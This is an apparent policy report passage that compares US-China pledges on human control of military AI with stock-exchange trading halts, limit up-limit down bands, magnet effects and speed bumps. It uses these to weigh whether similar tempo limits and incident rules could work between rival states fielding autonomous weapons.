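The two governments did publish a joint text from Shenzhen, but it does not mention AI. Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin there on the same day, and the three leaders issued a declaration on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House released it as *U.S.-Russia-China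 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

The American and Chinese governments were able to agree on wording that week and publish it within hours, but they did not do so for human control of military AI. Perhaps the leaders discussed it only briefly and left the drafting to officials. Perhaps China agreed in private but did not want to be held to it in public. Or Bessent may have given Xi's general remark about human control a military meaning that Xi did not intend. The Chinese account fits this last explanation slightly better, because in 2024 Beijing was willing to publish the sentence on nuclear weapons once both sides had settled it. But Bessent had handled the AI talks before the September summit, so he was in a good position to know what each side meant.

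The November understanding has no published text yet, so it is safest to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The Lima sentence is still the only statement on military AI that both governments have published in matching terms.

The promised dialogue on nuclear risks might let officials say more about human control, but it has no timetable. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

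### Are promises like these worth anything?

Critics can object that the Lima sentence required neither country to give anything up. Sullivan admitted that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to a machine, and American policy already required a human in the loop. A state gives up very little by promising not to do what it had no plans to do, and its rival learns little about its intentions from the promise. Agreeing to hold fire for 20 seconds would be a larger concession, because the state might need that time.

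I think this complaint is right about the present but less convincing about the future. Automatic retaliation might look attractive if warning times shrank or a state came to fear that a first strike would kill its leaders. To adopt it, a government that had promised to keep people in control would have to break its word or stretch the meaning of "control", and officials who opposed the change could cite the promise. No one knows how much that would weigh against a real fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

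Critics can also say that nobody can check such a promise. War on the Rocks makes this point about the September plans, and it applies equally to Lima. The two countries also promised in 1998 not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other, and neither could confirm that the other had kept the promise. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the three-power declaration's line on nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

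Defenders of the Lima sentence mostly accept that it is thin. They argue that two rivals now share a norm where they had none, and that officials can use it to start defining terms. Negotiators on either side can now point to a sentence that both presidents approved and ask what "human control" means in practice, including which steps a person performs and what that person sees. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told VOA that the most realistic aim for now was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at a panel that the limited results of September may already be close to the most that the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up, which makes both sides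 wary of cooperating.

The record since 2024 partly supports this defence. The idea of human control survived the change of president, which Sullivan could not promise, and both governments have returned to it. They have been slower to define their terms. Between Lima and Shenzhen, the subject grew from nuclear weapons to AI in general and then, on Bessent's account, to "major military actions", while the wording became less precise. If the next round of talks only adds another broad principle, the critics will have the stronger case. Even a narrow definition of one term would be a better sign.

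None of these texts specifies how long a person must have to decide or how fast decisions may be made. Under the Lima sentence, a leader who has ten seconds to approve a nuclear strike controls the decision just as much as one who has ten minutes. Each country could therefore keep shortening the time it gives people to decide and still claim to have honored all its promises.

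## How do stock exchanges stop trading when prices move too fast?

Competing US stock exchanges have rules for halting trading that set exact thresholds and times, down to the second, unlike the American and Chinese promises about human control. Software places many of the orders on these exchanges within fractions of a second. The main rules came after a crash in 2010, when automated traders drove prices down by reacting to one another.

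### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Two federal agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and their staffs published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5%. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

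At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was programmed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, which combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price, it had needed more than five hours to sell as many.

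High-frequency traders, firms that use software to trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they resold many of them, and their trading raised total volume. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

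By then few other buyers remained, and the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. The pause may not have caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway.

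The exchange's software had paused trading because it predicted a further fall in the price. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software pauses trading if the waiting stop-loss orders would move the E-Mini more than six points, which was then about half a per cent. Nobody could have stepped in by hand, because the price had fallen 12.75 points in roughly half a second just before the pause, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner.

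Many individual stocks kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and how much more their firm could afford to lose. Some feared a disaster that they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew completely, and others switched to manual trading but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

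Each firm in effect had its own circuit breaker, followed by a human checkpoint. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at the same time, hardly any buyers were left. Some sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to meet a duty to quote at all times. Shares in some companies traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

At its lowest point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points, and the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most stocks had recovered by about 3 p.m. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., so an investor who had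 sold at half the 2:40 price could not have the sale reversed.

### Why the circuit breakers of 1988 did not fire

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole market, adopted after the Dow fell almost 23% on 19 October 1987. The day after that fall, exchanges halted individual stocks as problems arose, and the main options exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with each other. A year later, the securities and futures markets agreed to replace such improvised stops with planned halts that would apply to all these markets together.

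By 2010 the first of these halts required a fall of about 10% in the Dow. SEC (2010) slides from that May put the Dow's fall at its low at 9.16%, and the S&P 500's at 8.58%. A slightly deeper fall would not have stopped trading either, because after 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall could do so. The breakers were better suited to a day like the one in 1987, when prices fell for hours, than to a plunge of a few minutes.

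Market-wide circuit breakers also could not detect much of the damage because they tracked an index of many companies, which may move very little when one stock loses nearly all its value. The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC found that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. prices on May 6, 2010. The other 14% fell further, some of them to a penny.

### One exchange slows down and the others do not

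Some exchanges had their own ways to slow trading. When a stock's price moved too quickly on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the exchange slowed trading in that stock so that more buyers or sellers could arrive. But the same stock traded in many other places, which continued at full speed.

Suppose buyers want 10,000 shares of a company at around $50, with orders for 6,000 on the NYSE and 4,000 elsewhere. Someone wants to sell 5,000 shares immediately. Normally, all 5,000 could sell at around $50. If the NYSE slows down and the seller refuses to wait, only 4,000 sell near that price, and the other 1,000 go to whoever has left a much lower bid. The slower exchange also loses business to its competitors.

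Investigators treated this as a hypothesis. The preliminary report records the view that the NYSE's slowdown took buyers out of the market and made some falls worse, but also the view that it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The report also describes a second way in which exchanges became disconnected from one another. A rule let an exchange stop sending orders to another that repeatedly failed to respond within one second. Two exchanges used this rule against NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, shortly before 2:40 p.m., which may have cut some sellers off from buyers there.

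CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago futures exchange, urged regulators to require uniform price limits for shares and share futures, as well as trading pauses like its own. It had an interest in presenting its system as the model. But the argument for uniform rules doesn't depend on that system, because a pause on one exchange does little to stop a seller who can trade on another.

### Market-wide halts

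The exchanges replaced the thresholds of the old market-wide breakers in 2013. The rules now compare the S&P 500 with its close on the previous trading day:

- After a 7% fall, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes.
- After a 13% fall, it stops for another 15 minutes.
- After a 20% fall, it stops for the rest of the day.

If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The first two apply only until 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, and each can halt trading only once a day. The third applies at any time.

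These rules would have halted trading on 6 May 2010, but probably not much before the low. The main indices were already down a little over 4% when the plunge began, so the S&P 500 would have reached a 7% loss only partway through it. A halt triggered by the index also can't protect a single stock that collapses while the rest of the market is calm, so the exchanges needed another rule for that case.

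### Limit up-limit down

The exchanges' first attempt was single-stock circuit breakers, introduced within weeks of the crash. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes. The exchanges started with the companies in the S&P 500 and later added nearly all other stocks, with wider thresholds for many of them. The weakness was that a breaker could react only after a trade had happened at a bad price.

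Limit up-limit down, which replaced these breakers, forbids the bad trade itself. The official LULD Plan website sets out the calculation, which works roughly as follows during the trading day:

1. Take the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. This is the reference price. Once set, it stays in force for at least 30 seconds, and it changes only if the new average differs by at least 1%.
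2. Add a fixed percentage to the reference price, and subtract the same percentage, to get an upper and a lower band. No exchange may carry out a trade outside them.
3. If the cheapest offer to sell anywhere in the market is exactly at the lower band, the stock enters a "limit state". The same happens if the highest bid is exactly at the upper band.
4. Wait 15 seconds. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band in that time, normal trading goes on.
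5. Otherwise, the exchange on which the company is listed declares a five-minute pause everywhere. It can extend the pause by another five minutes.

The percentage depends on the stock's price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, along with some exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
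|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day these percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for the cheaper ones in Tier 2.

### What happens to a $100 stock

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $100, so its price bands are $95 and $105. At 11:00:00 a fund starts selling a large block of shares with an algorithm that ignores the price. Within ten seconds the fund has filled every order to buy at $95 or more. The next bid is $94, but the rules forbid trades below $95. The fund's remaining shares are on offer at $95, so the stock enters a limit state at 11:00:10.

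If buyers take all of those shares by 11:00:25, or the fund withdraws them, trading continues. If some are still on offer, the listing exchange pauses the stock until 11:05:25. Buyers and sellers can use the pause to check the news and enter new orders. If the company really has lost a large contract, the stock may reopen at $91, with new bands at $86.45 and $95.55. The rule therefore allows the price to fall for good reason but prevents a sudden sale at a penny.

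The bands move with the price, so a stock that falls slowly can lose much of its value without reaching them. Suppose the $100 stock drops by 50 cents a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average is then only about $1.25 above the current price, and the stock stays inside its bands even with the delay in updating the reference price. After an hour it costs $70, and trading has never paused. If it fell by $2 a minute instead, it would hit the lower band after about three minutes, at around $94.

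Limit up-limit down limits how fast a price can move, while market-wide halts depend on how far the index has fallen since the previous day, no matter how slowly. Neither slows the traders' software. Under such rules, high-frequency traders could still trade 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds, as long as the price stayed within its bands.

Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. There were about 43 pauses on an average trading day, mostly in the stocks of smaller companies. The roughly 1,000 company stocks in Tier 1 together had one pause every two or three days. By contrast, the current market-wide halts have stopped trading on only four days, all in March 2020.

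Trading in a stock can also stall without the stock entering a limit state. Suppose the lower price band is $95, the highest bid is $94 and the lowest offer is $97. Nobody can trade against the bid because it is below the band, but no offer is resting at $95. This is called a straddle state. The 15-second countdown doesn't start, and the listing exchange decides whether to pause the stock. The system therefore relies partly on human judgement, but only when the price is not moving from trade to trade.

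### Who is bound, and by what

Limit up-limit down is a joint plan that the exchanges and FINRA filed with the SEC in April 2011. By May 2026 it had 18 parties: FINRA and 17 exchanges. Three companies (Cboe, Nasdaq and the owner of the NYSE) own 12 of those exchanges, so there are fewer rivals than parties. A committee with one representative from each party runs the plan and proposes changes, which the SEC must approve.

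Once the SEC approves the plan, the parties are legally required to comply, and the SEC can take action against any that don't. A new exchange can't gain an advantage by staying outside the plan. When the SEC approved the Texas Stock Exchange in 2025, one of its conditions was that the exchange join the plan, according to a notice from the SEC (2026).

Because FINRA is a member, the rule also covers trades that brokers arrange away from the exchanges. Every trading venue must have and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the bands. This standard is easier to meet than a promise that no such trade will happen, since one stray trade doesn't by itself prove that the policies weren't reasonably designed.

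The exchanges also need to use the same price bands. If each calculated its own average, one might pause a stock while another kept trading it. Two central data processors therefore collect prices from all the venues and publish a single pair of bands for each stock. They also mark the quote that puts a stock into a limit state, so the 15 seconds start at the same point for everyone. Only the listing exchange can then declare the pause. Nasdaq runs one of the processors and a subsidiary of the NYSE runs the other, so competitors rely on each other's calculations, which they can check because the trades and the formula are public.

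The plan does not cover options, and the Chicago futures exchange, where the 2010 crash began, is not a party to it. That exchange has its own price limits and pauses, and it coordinates with the stock exchanges on market-wide halts.

### From a pilot to trading at night

The SEC approved limit up-limit down as a pilot on 31 May 2012, and the exchanges began using it in April 2013. They amended it repeatedly before the SEC made it permanent on 11 April 2019. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) also ended the doubling of price bands in the first 15 minutes of the day and, for the more expensive Tier 2 stocks, before the close.

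One commenter on that change wanted people from outside the exchanges and FINRA, such as fund advisers and brokers, to sit on the committee. An advisory committee now gives feedback, but the committee itself still consists of the parties' own representatives, so the parties also evaluate their own rule. In their report for 2025, they found no need to recalibrate the bands, and they made no substantive amendments that year. The table above shows the daytime percentages in force in 2026.

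Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* reports that Nasdaq and four other exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, from 6 December 2026. Overnight trading makes up only 0.8% of the value of US share trading, but prices can move a lot at night. Gupta cites a Bloomberg analysis of S&P 500 futures in which the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. accounted for about 5% of the trading volume and 14% of the daily price variance.

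In August the SEC approved price bands for those hours, which should start on the same day as the longer trading. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the listing exchange sets the bands once each evening from two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher price. If the $100 stock closes at $100 and rises to $104 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $80 and $124.80 all night. Very low-priced stocks get wider bands.

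These bands don't move during the night, so they limit how far a price can go but not how fast. The $100 stock could drop from $124 to $80 in a second without breaking the rule. When a price reaches a band, no 15-second countdown starts and trading doesn't pause automatically. The listing exchange may halt the stock if it thinks this necessary, for instance because traders keep placing orders outside the bands. Trading in the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends.

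The SEC reasoned that there would be more buyers and sellers by then, and noted that the private trading platforms already open at night use similar 20% bands. It also called the rule a first step, and the exchanges will propose a permanent version after collecting data on overnight trading. For now, neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., when many companies publish their results. The exchanges left those hours free so that prices could adjust to the news.

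## Do trading halts and speed bumps work, and would they work between states?

A poorly designed trading halt can do harm. On 24 August 2015, pauses in single stocks and funds hindered a recovery, and in January 2016 China dropped a new market-wide circuit breaker after four trading days. The American market-wide halts of March 2020 went better, although economists disagree about how much they helped.

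### 24 August 2015

US markets opened sharply lower that Monday after a sell-off in Asia. The most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% below Friday's close before regular trading began at 9:30 a.m., according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of securities and trade like shares. A fund's price should stay close to the value of its basket. But nearly half the securities in these baskets did not start trading at the New York open, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and fund prices plunged. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products.

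Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of these halts interrupted securities that were climbing back from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $50 drops to $35 within seconds and trading pauses. Buyers and sellers might now agree on $49, but the exchange's reopening rules allow only a limited move from the last price, so the fund reopens at $38.50. Buyers push it straight to its upper price band, and trading pauses again.

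The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Trading paused in 90 of them, more than four times in 50 of those and 11 times in one. The analysis also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the price of the matching futures. The third strayed far from it and paused twice. Between those pauses, its buying and selling prices were at one point more than 250 times as far apart as average.

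The trouble began before the pauses, which Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace to a surge in trading when fewer firms were offering to buy and sell. The reopening rules then made things worse, partly because each exchange had its own. ICI, the trade body for American investment funds, called for a uniform process. The SEC approved one in January 2017, under which no exchange may reopen a security before its listing exchange does, unless the listing exchange has a technical failure (Pollackov, in *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*).

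### Four days in China

China's regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the index reached 7%. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed, when the market had been open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the stock market lost more than 10% over the four days although there was no major economic news.

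The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5%, triggering a half-hour halt. When trading resumed, prices quickly fell to the second threshold, 550 points down, and the market closed early. In both countries the first threshold was low, the second was close to it, and reaching the second ended trading for the day, so after the first halt investors had good reason to sell before the second.

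### The magnet effect

In what economists call the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models how this could happen even among calm investors in a well-functioning market.

The model has two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists. While the market is open, the optimists borrow money to hold more shares than they could otherwise afford. They can risk this because they can sell quickly if the price drops. During a halt they can't sell and might be unable to repay their loans, so they have to stop borrowing by the time it begins. That leaves more shares for the pessimists, who will hold them only at a price they consider fair, so the price at the moment of the halt reflects only what the pessimists believe.

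Suppose optimists own 90% of all wealth and think the market is worth 100, while pessimists think it is worth 90. As long as trading can continue, the price is roughly the wealth-weighted average of the two views, 99. A halt lowers it to 90, a drop of 9. If the pessimists owned half of the wealth, the price would start at 95 and drop by only 5. A halt can therefore disturb the market more when there are few pessimists, a result described as surprising in the 2017 draft.

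Investors expect this, so the optimists start to sell before the index reaches the threshold. The closer it gets, the more they sell, which makes the index more likely to reach the threshold than it would have been without the rule. A regulator who picks a threshold by studying years without a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will halt trading.

The model also gives some support for halts, because a tighter threshold makes very large differences between a day's highest and lowest price rarer, even though prices fluctuate more within that range. The draft assumes a market without flaws, so it can't show any benefit from a halt correcting them. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

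### Did traders rush to sell?

Chen's team checked the model against trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, prices became more volatile, sudden falls became more likely and trading increased as the index got closer to a threshold. This fits the model, but an index only gets near a threshold on a day of bad news, and bad news also makes markets volatile.

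The Chinese study handles this problem better because it compares the four days with a period just before them, when there was no breaker but the index also fell far enough to have set one off. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold, which did not happen in the earlier period. The magnet effect appeared only in these jumps, not in steady declines or ordinary volatility. Four days are a small sample, and the memory of the first halt may have frightened investors as much as the rule did.

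Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the American trading halts of March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. The percentages below are changes in the S&P 500 from its previous close.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

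These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, advised by trading and investment firms, so its members were judging their own rules. The group found that all of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and volatility soon subsided.

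They found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07% and then turned around without a halt, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the second threshold without reaching it. Both cases count against a strong magnet effect. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad overnight news, which left little time for a rush, so only 18 March was a real test. They drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which ends trading for the day, because the market has never come near it under the present rules. In China, the end-of-day threshold was the one traders reached within minutes.

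Other studies of March 2020 are broadly favourable. WFE, the trade body of the world's exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose right after reopening, but that the halts also encouraged purchases of the hardest-hit stocks. But Chen told Vereckey that there had been "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them. This dispute may never be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without the halts.

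Chen recommends setting halt thresholds well outside a market's normal movements and watching for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which halts triggered by volatility have a weaker magnet effect than halts triggered by price.

### The race for microseconds

Halts stop trading for minutes at a time but don't slow traders down once it resumes. Some economists think the speed itself is wasteful because traders use much of it for latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public news by reacting to it first.

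Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00. The price of a related futures contract in Chicago then rises, and everyone watching can work out that the share is now worth £10.02. The firm sends a cancellation, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so a rival can buy the share for £10.00 only if its order arrives before the cancellation.

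These races had been hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the traders who lost. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained London Stock Exchange records that included every failed attempt to buy or cancel. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

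The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this, because a firm that expects to lose some races charges everybody a little more to trade. The cost is around £5 on a trade of £100,000, which few investors would notice. These figures are more than ten years old.

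### Batch auctions and speed bumps

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed the frequent batch auction as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the trades at a single price. In the London example, the firm would usually have time to withdraw its £10.00 offer. If it didn't, its rivals would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise to about £10.02. A lead of five microseconds would help only if the news arrived in the last five microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 20,000. Traders could still use fast software, but they would gain almost nothing by making it slightly faster. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

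The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. The delay works because IEX exempts itself. Some customers leave orders whose price follows the wider market, and IEX can update those prices while a faster trader's order is still in the coil. An equal delay for everyone would not change whose message arrives first, because messages leave the coil in the same sequence they enter it.

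Both remedies are meant to make racing less profitable, not to keep humans in control. Neither gives a person time to think, because a tenth of a second is too short to read a price, let alone judge it.

Few exchanges have slowed down in either way, largely because they make money from speed. Trading firms pay them for faster data and for space to put computers next to the exchange's own, and would pay less if microseconds stopped mattering. An exchange that slows down alone also risks losing orders to its competitors. Trading firms face a similar problem, because the first to stop investing in speed would lose more races to the others. The top six firms won 82% of the London races, so the firms best placed to end the contest were also benefiting most from it.

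Regulators could have forced all exchanges to slow down together, as they did with halts. But many have investigated high-frequency trading without agreeing on what, if anything, to do about it. Latency arbitrage costs investors a little every day, but it has never caused damage as obvious as the crash of 6 May 2010.

### A market with no common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock in many countries and have no shared circuit breaker. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrencies fell most that evening, after American stock exchanges had closed for the weekend.

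Many crypto traders borrow most of what they invest. Someone who puts up $10 to hold $100 of Bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's software automatically sells the position when the trader's own money is nearly gone. As with the stop-loss orders of 2010, each forced sale can trigger the next. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way within about 24 hours, the largest such total recorded until then, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

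Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Some Binance customers had pledged USDe as security for their loans. The software valued it at the Binance price and sold their positions as well. Binance later compensated customers.

A pause on Binance alone would have had limited effect, because the same coins were trading on dozens of other exchanges. A common halt might have given lenders time to notice that the USDe price was wrong, but it would also have trapped people who wanted to get out, and the model of Chen and his co-authors suggests that some would have rushed to sell before it. In this episode, a chain of automatic sales ran without any common way to interrupt it. How much a halt would have saved is unknown, and heavy borrowing had already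 made this market more fragile than the stock market.

### Rivals without a regulator

States resemble the crypto exchanges more than the stock exchanges, because no authority can stop them all at once. They would also have no regulator to help fix faulty rules. The American exchanges changed their market-wide thresholds in 1997, 1998 and 2012, and their rules for reopening after a pause in 2017, each time because experience had revealed a fault. Two states would have to negotiate each change, possibly just after an incident for which each blamed the other. The first version of a tempo limit will probably have faults too, so states would do well to adopt it as a pilot that they must review, which is how the US rules began.

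Shared data may be even harder to replace. In March 2020 a central computer checked the S&P 500 every second and sent out the signal to halt trading, but the Chicago futures exchange did not receive it. Its staff listened in on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened before the threshold was reached, and they stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that minute. This delay occurred even though the institutions were friendly and had prepared for the event.

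Rival states have no common index to trigger a pause, and neither would trust one calculated by the other. If a drone crashes in a border zone, one government may say that the other shot it down, while the other says that the engine failed. A pause triggered by a shot would then start for only one side. States could still use a trigger that each can observe for itself, such as an aircraft crossing a particular line.

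Even a pause that starts on time for both sides may not affect them equally. A fifteen-minute trading halt is an inconvenience to most investors, but a ten-minute ceasefire between drone forces helps whichever side needs to reload or bring up reinforcements and hurts the side that was about to win. The two sides may not know beforehand which of them a pause would help, which could make the rule easier to agree on in peacetime than during a fight.

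Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the crash of 2010. In March 2020 they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through after the halts began. States cannot reverse the sinking of a submarine, so a halt between them has to come before the first lethal action to be worth much. Cyber operations are more like trading in this respect, because a disabled server can often be restarted, although deleted data may be gone for good.

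The most serious difference is what happens to a party that stops while its opponent does not. In 2015 owners of the paused S&P 500 fund could not trade while owners of two nearly identical funds could, but at worst they would lose some money. A ship whose missile defences are locked as a missile approaches may be lost with its crew. Any navy would insist on an override for such cases, but a commander who mistook a harmless aircraft for a missile could also use it. This is another reason to exempt interception and to pause only actions that a force can survive postponing, such as return fire.

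The magnet effect would also arise between states. In the earlier example, all armed drones in a border zone must hold fire for ten minutes after any one of them has fired. A commander who expects a fight then has a strong reason to fire first, and with as many drones as possible, because the rule forbids the other side to reply until the ten minutes are over. Evidence from markets suggests that the effect is strongest when everyday events come close to the threshold and the stop is long. A short pause that begins only after several shots would tempt commanders less. A minimum delay before every shot would avoid the problem, because there would be no threshold to race towards.

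An agreement could instead reduce what a party gains by being first, as a batch auction does. States cannot collect their attacks and carry them out at a single moment, but they can keep their forces apart. The two drones in the earlier example met after ten seconds because they started one kilometre apart. If an agreement kept them 50 kilometres apart, they would take more than eight minutes to meet, and neither side would have to slow down its software.

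## What limits have been proposed for autonomous weapons and cyber operations?

Most proposals for autonomous weapons and cyber operations would restrict where a machine may act, what it may attack or who must give the order, which would affect its speed only indirectly. Some come from researchers and the Red Cross. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they set a 2028 deadline for drafting an instrument that may or may not be binding.

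### Encounters between autonomous vehicles

Rivals will find it difficult to agree to keep drones 50 kilometres apart where both claim the right to be in the same waters. For such places, *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet a rival's.

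One hypothetical rule of this kind might require an uncrewed boat within 500 metres of a foreign warship to hold its course and not aim a weapon or a targeting radar at the ship. This would rule out some of the moves that a nervous captain, or the ship's own software, might interpret as the start of an attack. There would then be fewer occasions for a fast response, though the rule wouldn't slow any weapon.

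The main difficulty is that software needs exact distances, whereas a human sailor can interpret an instruction such as "avoid dangerous manoeuvres". A rival that knows a boat always turns away at 500 metres can herd it out of a strait. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing only on what their vehicles will never do and keeping the rest of the programming secret. A short list of forbidden moves would also fit the historical pattern in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which found that restraint lasts longer when the limit is simple and forces can keep to it in practice.

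### How long, where and how often a weapon may act by itself

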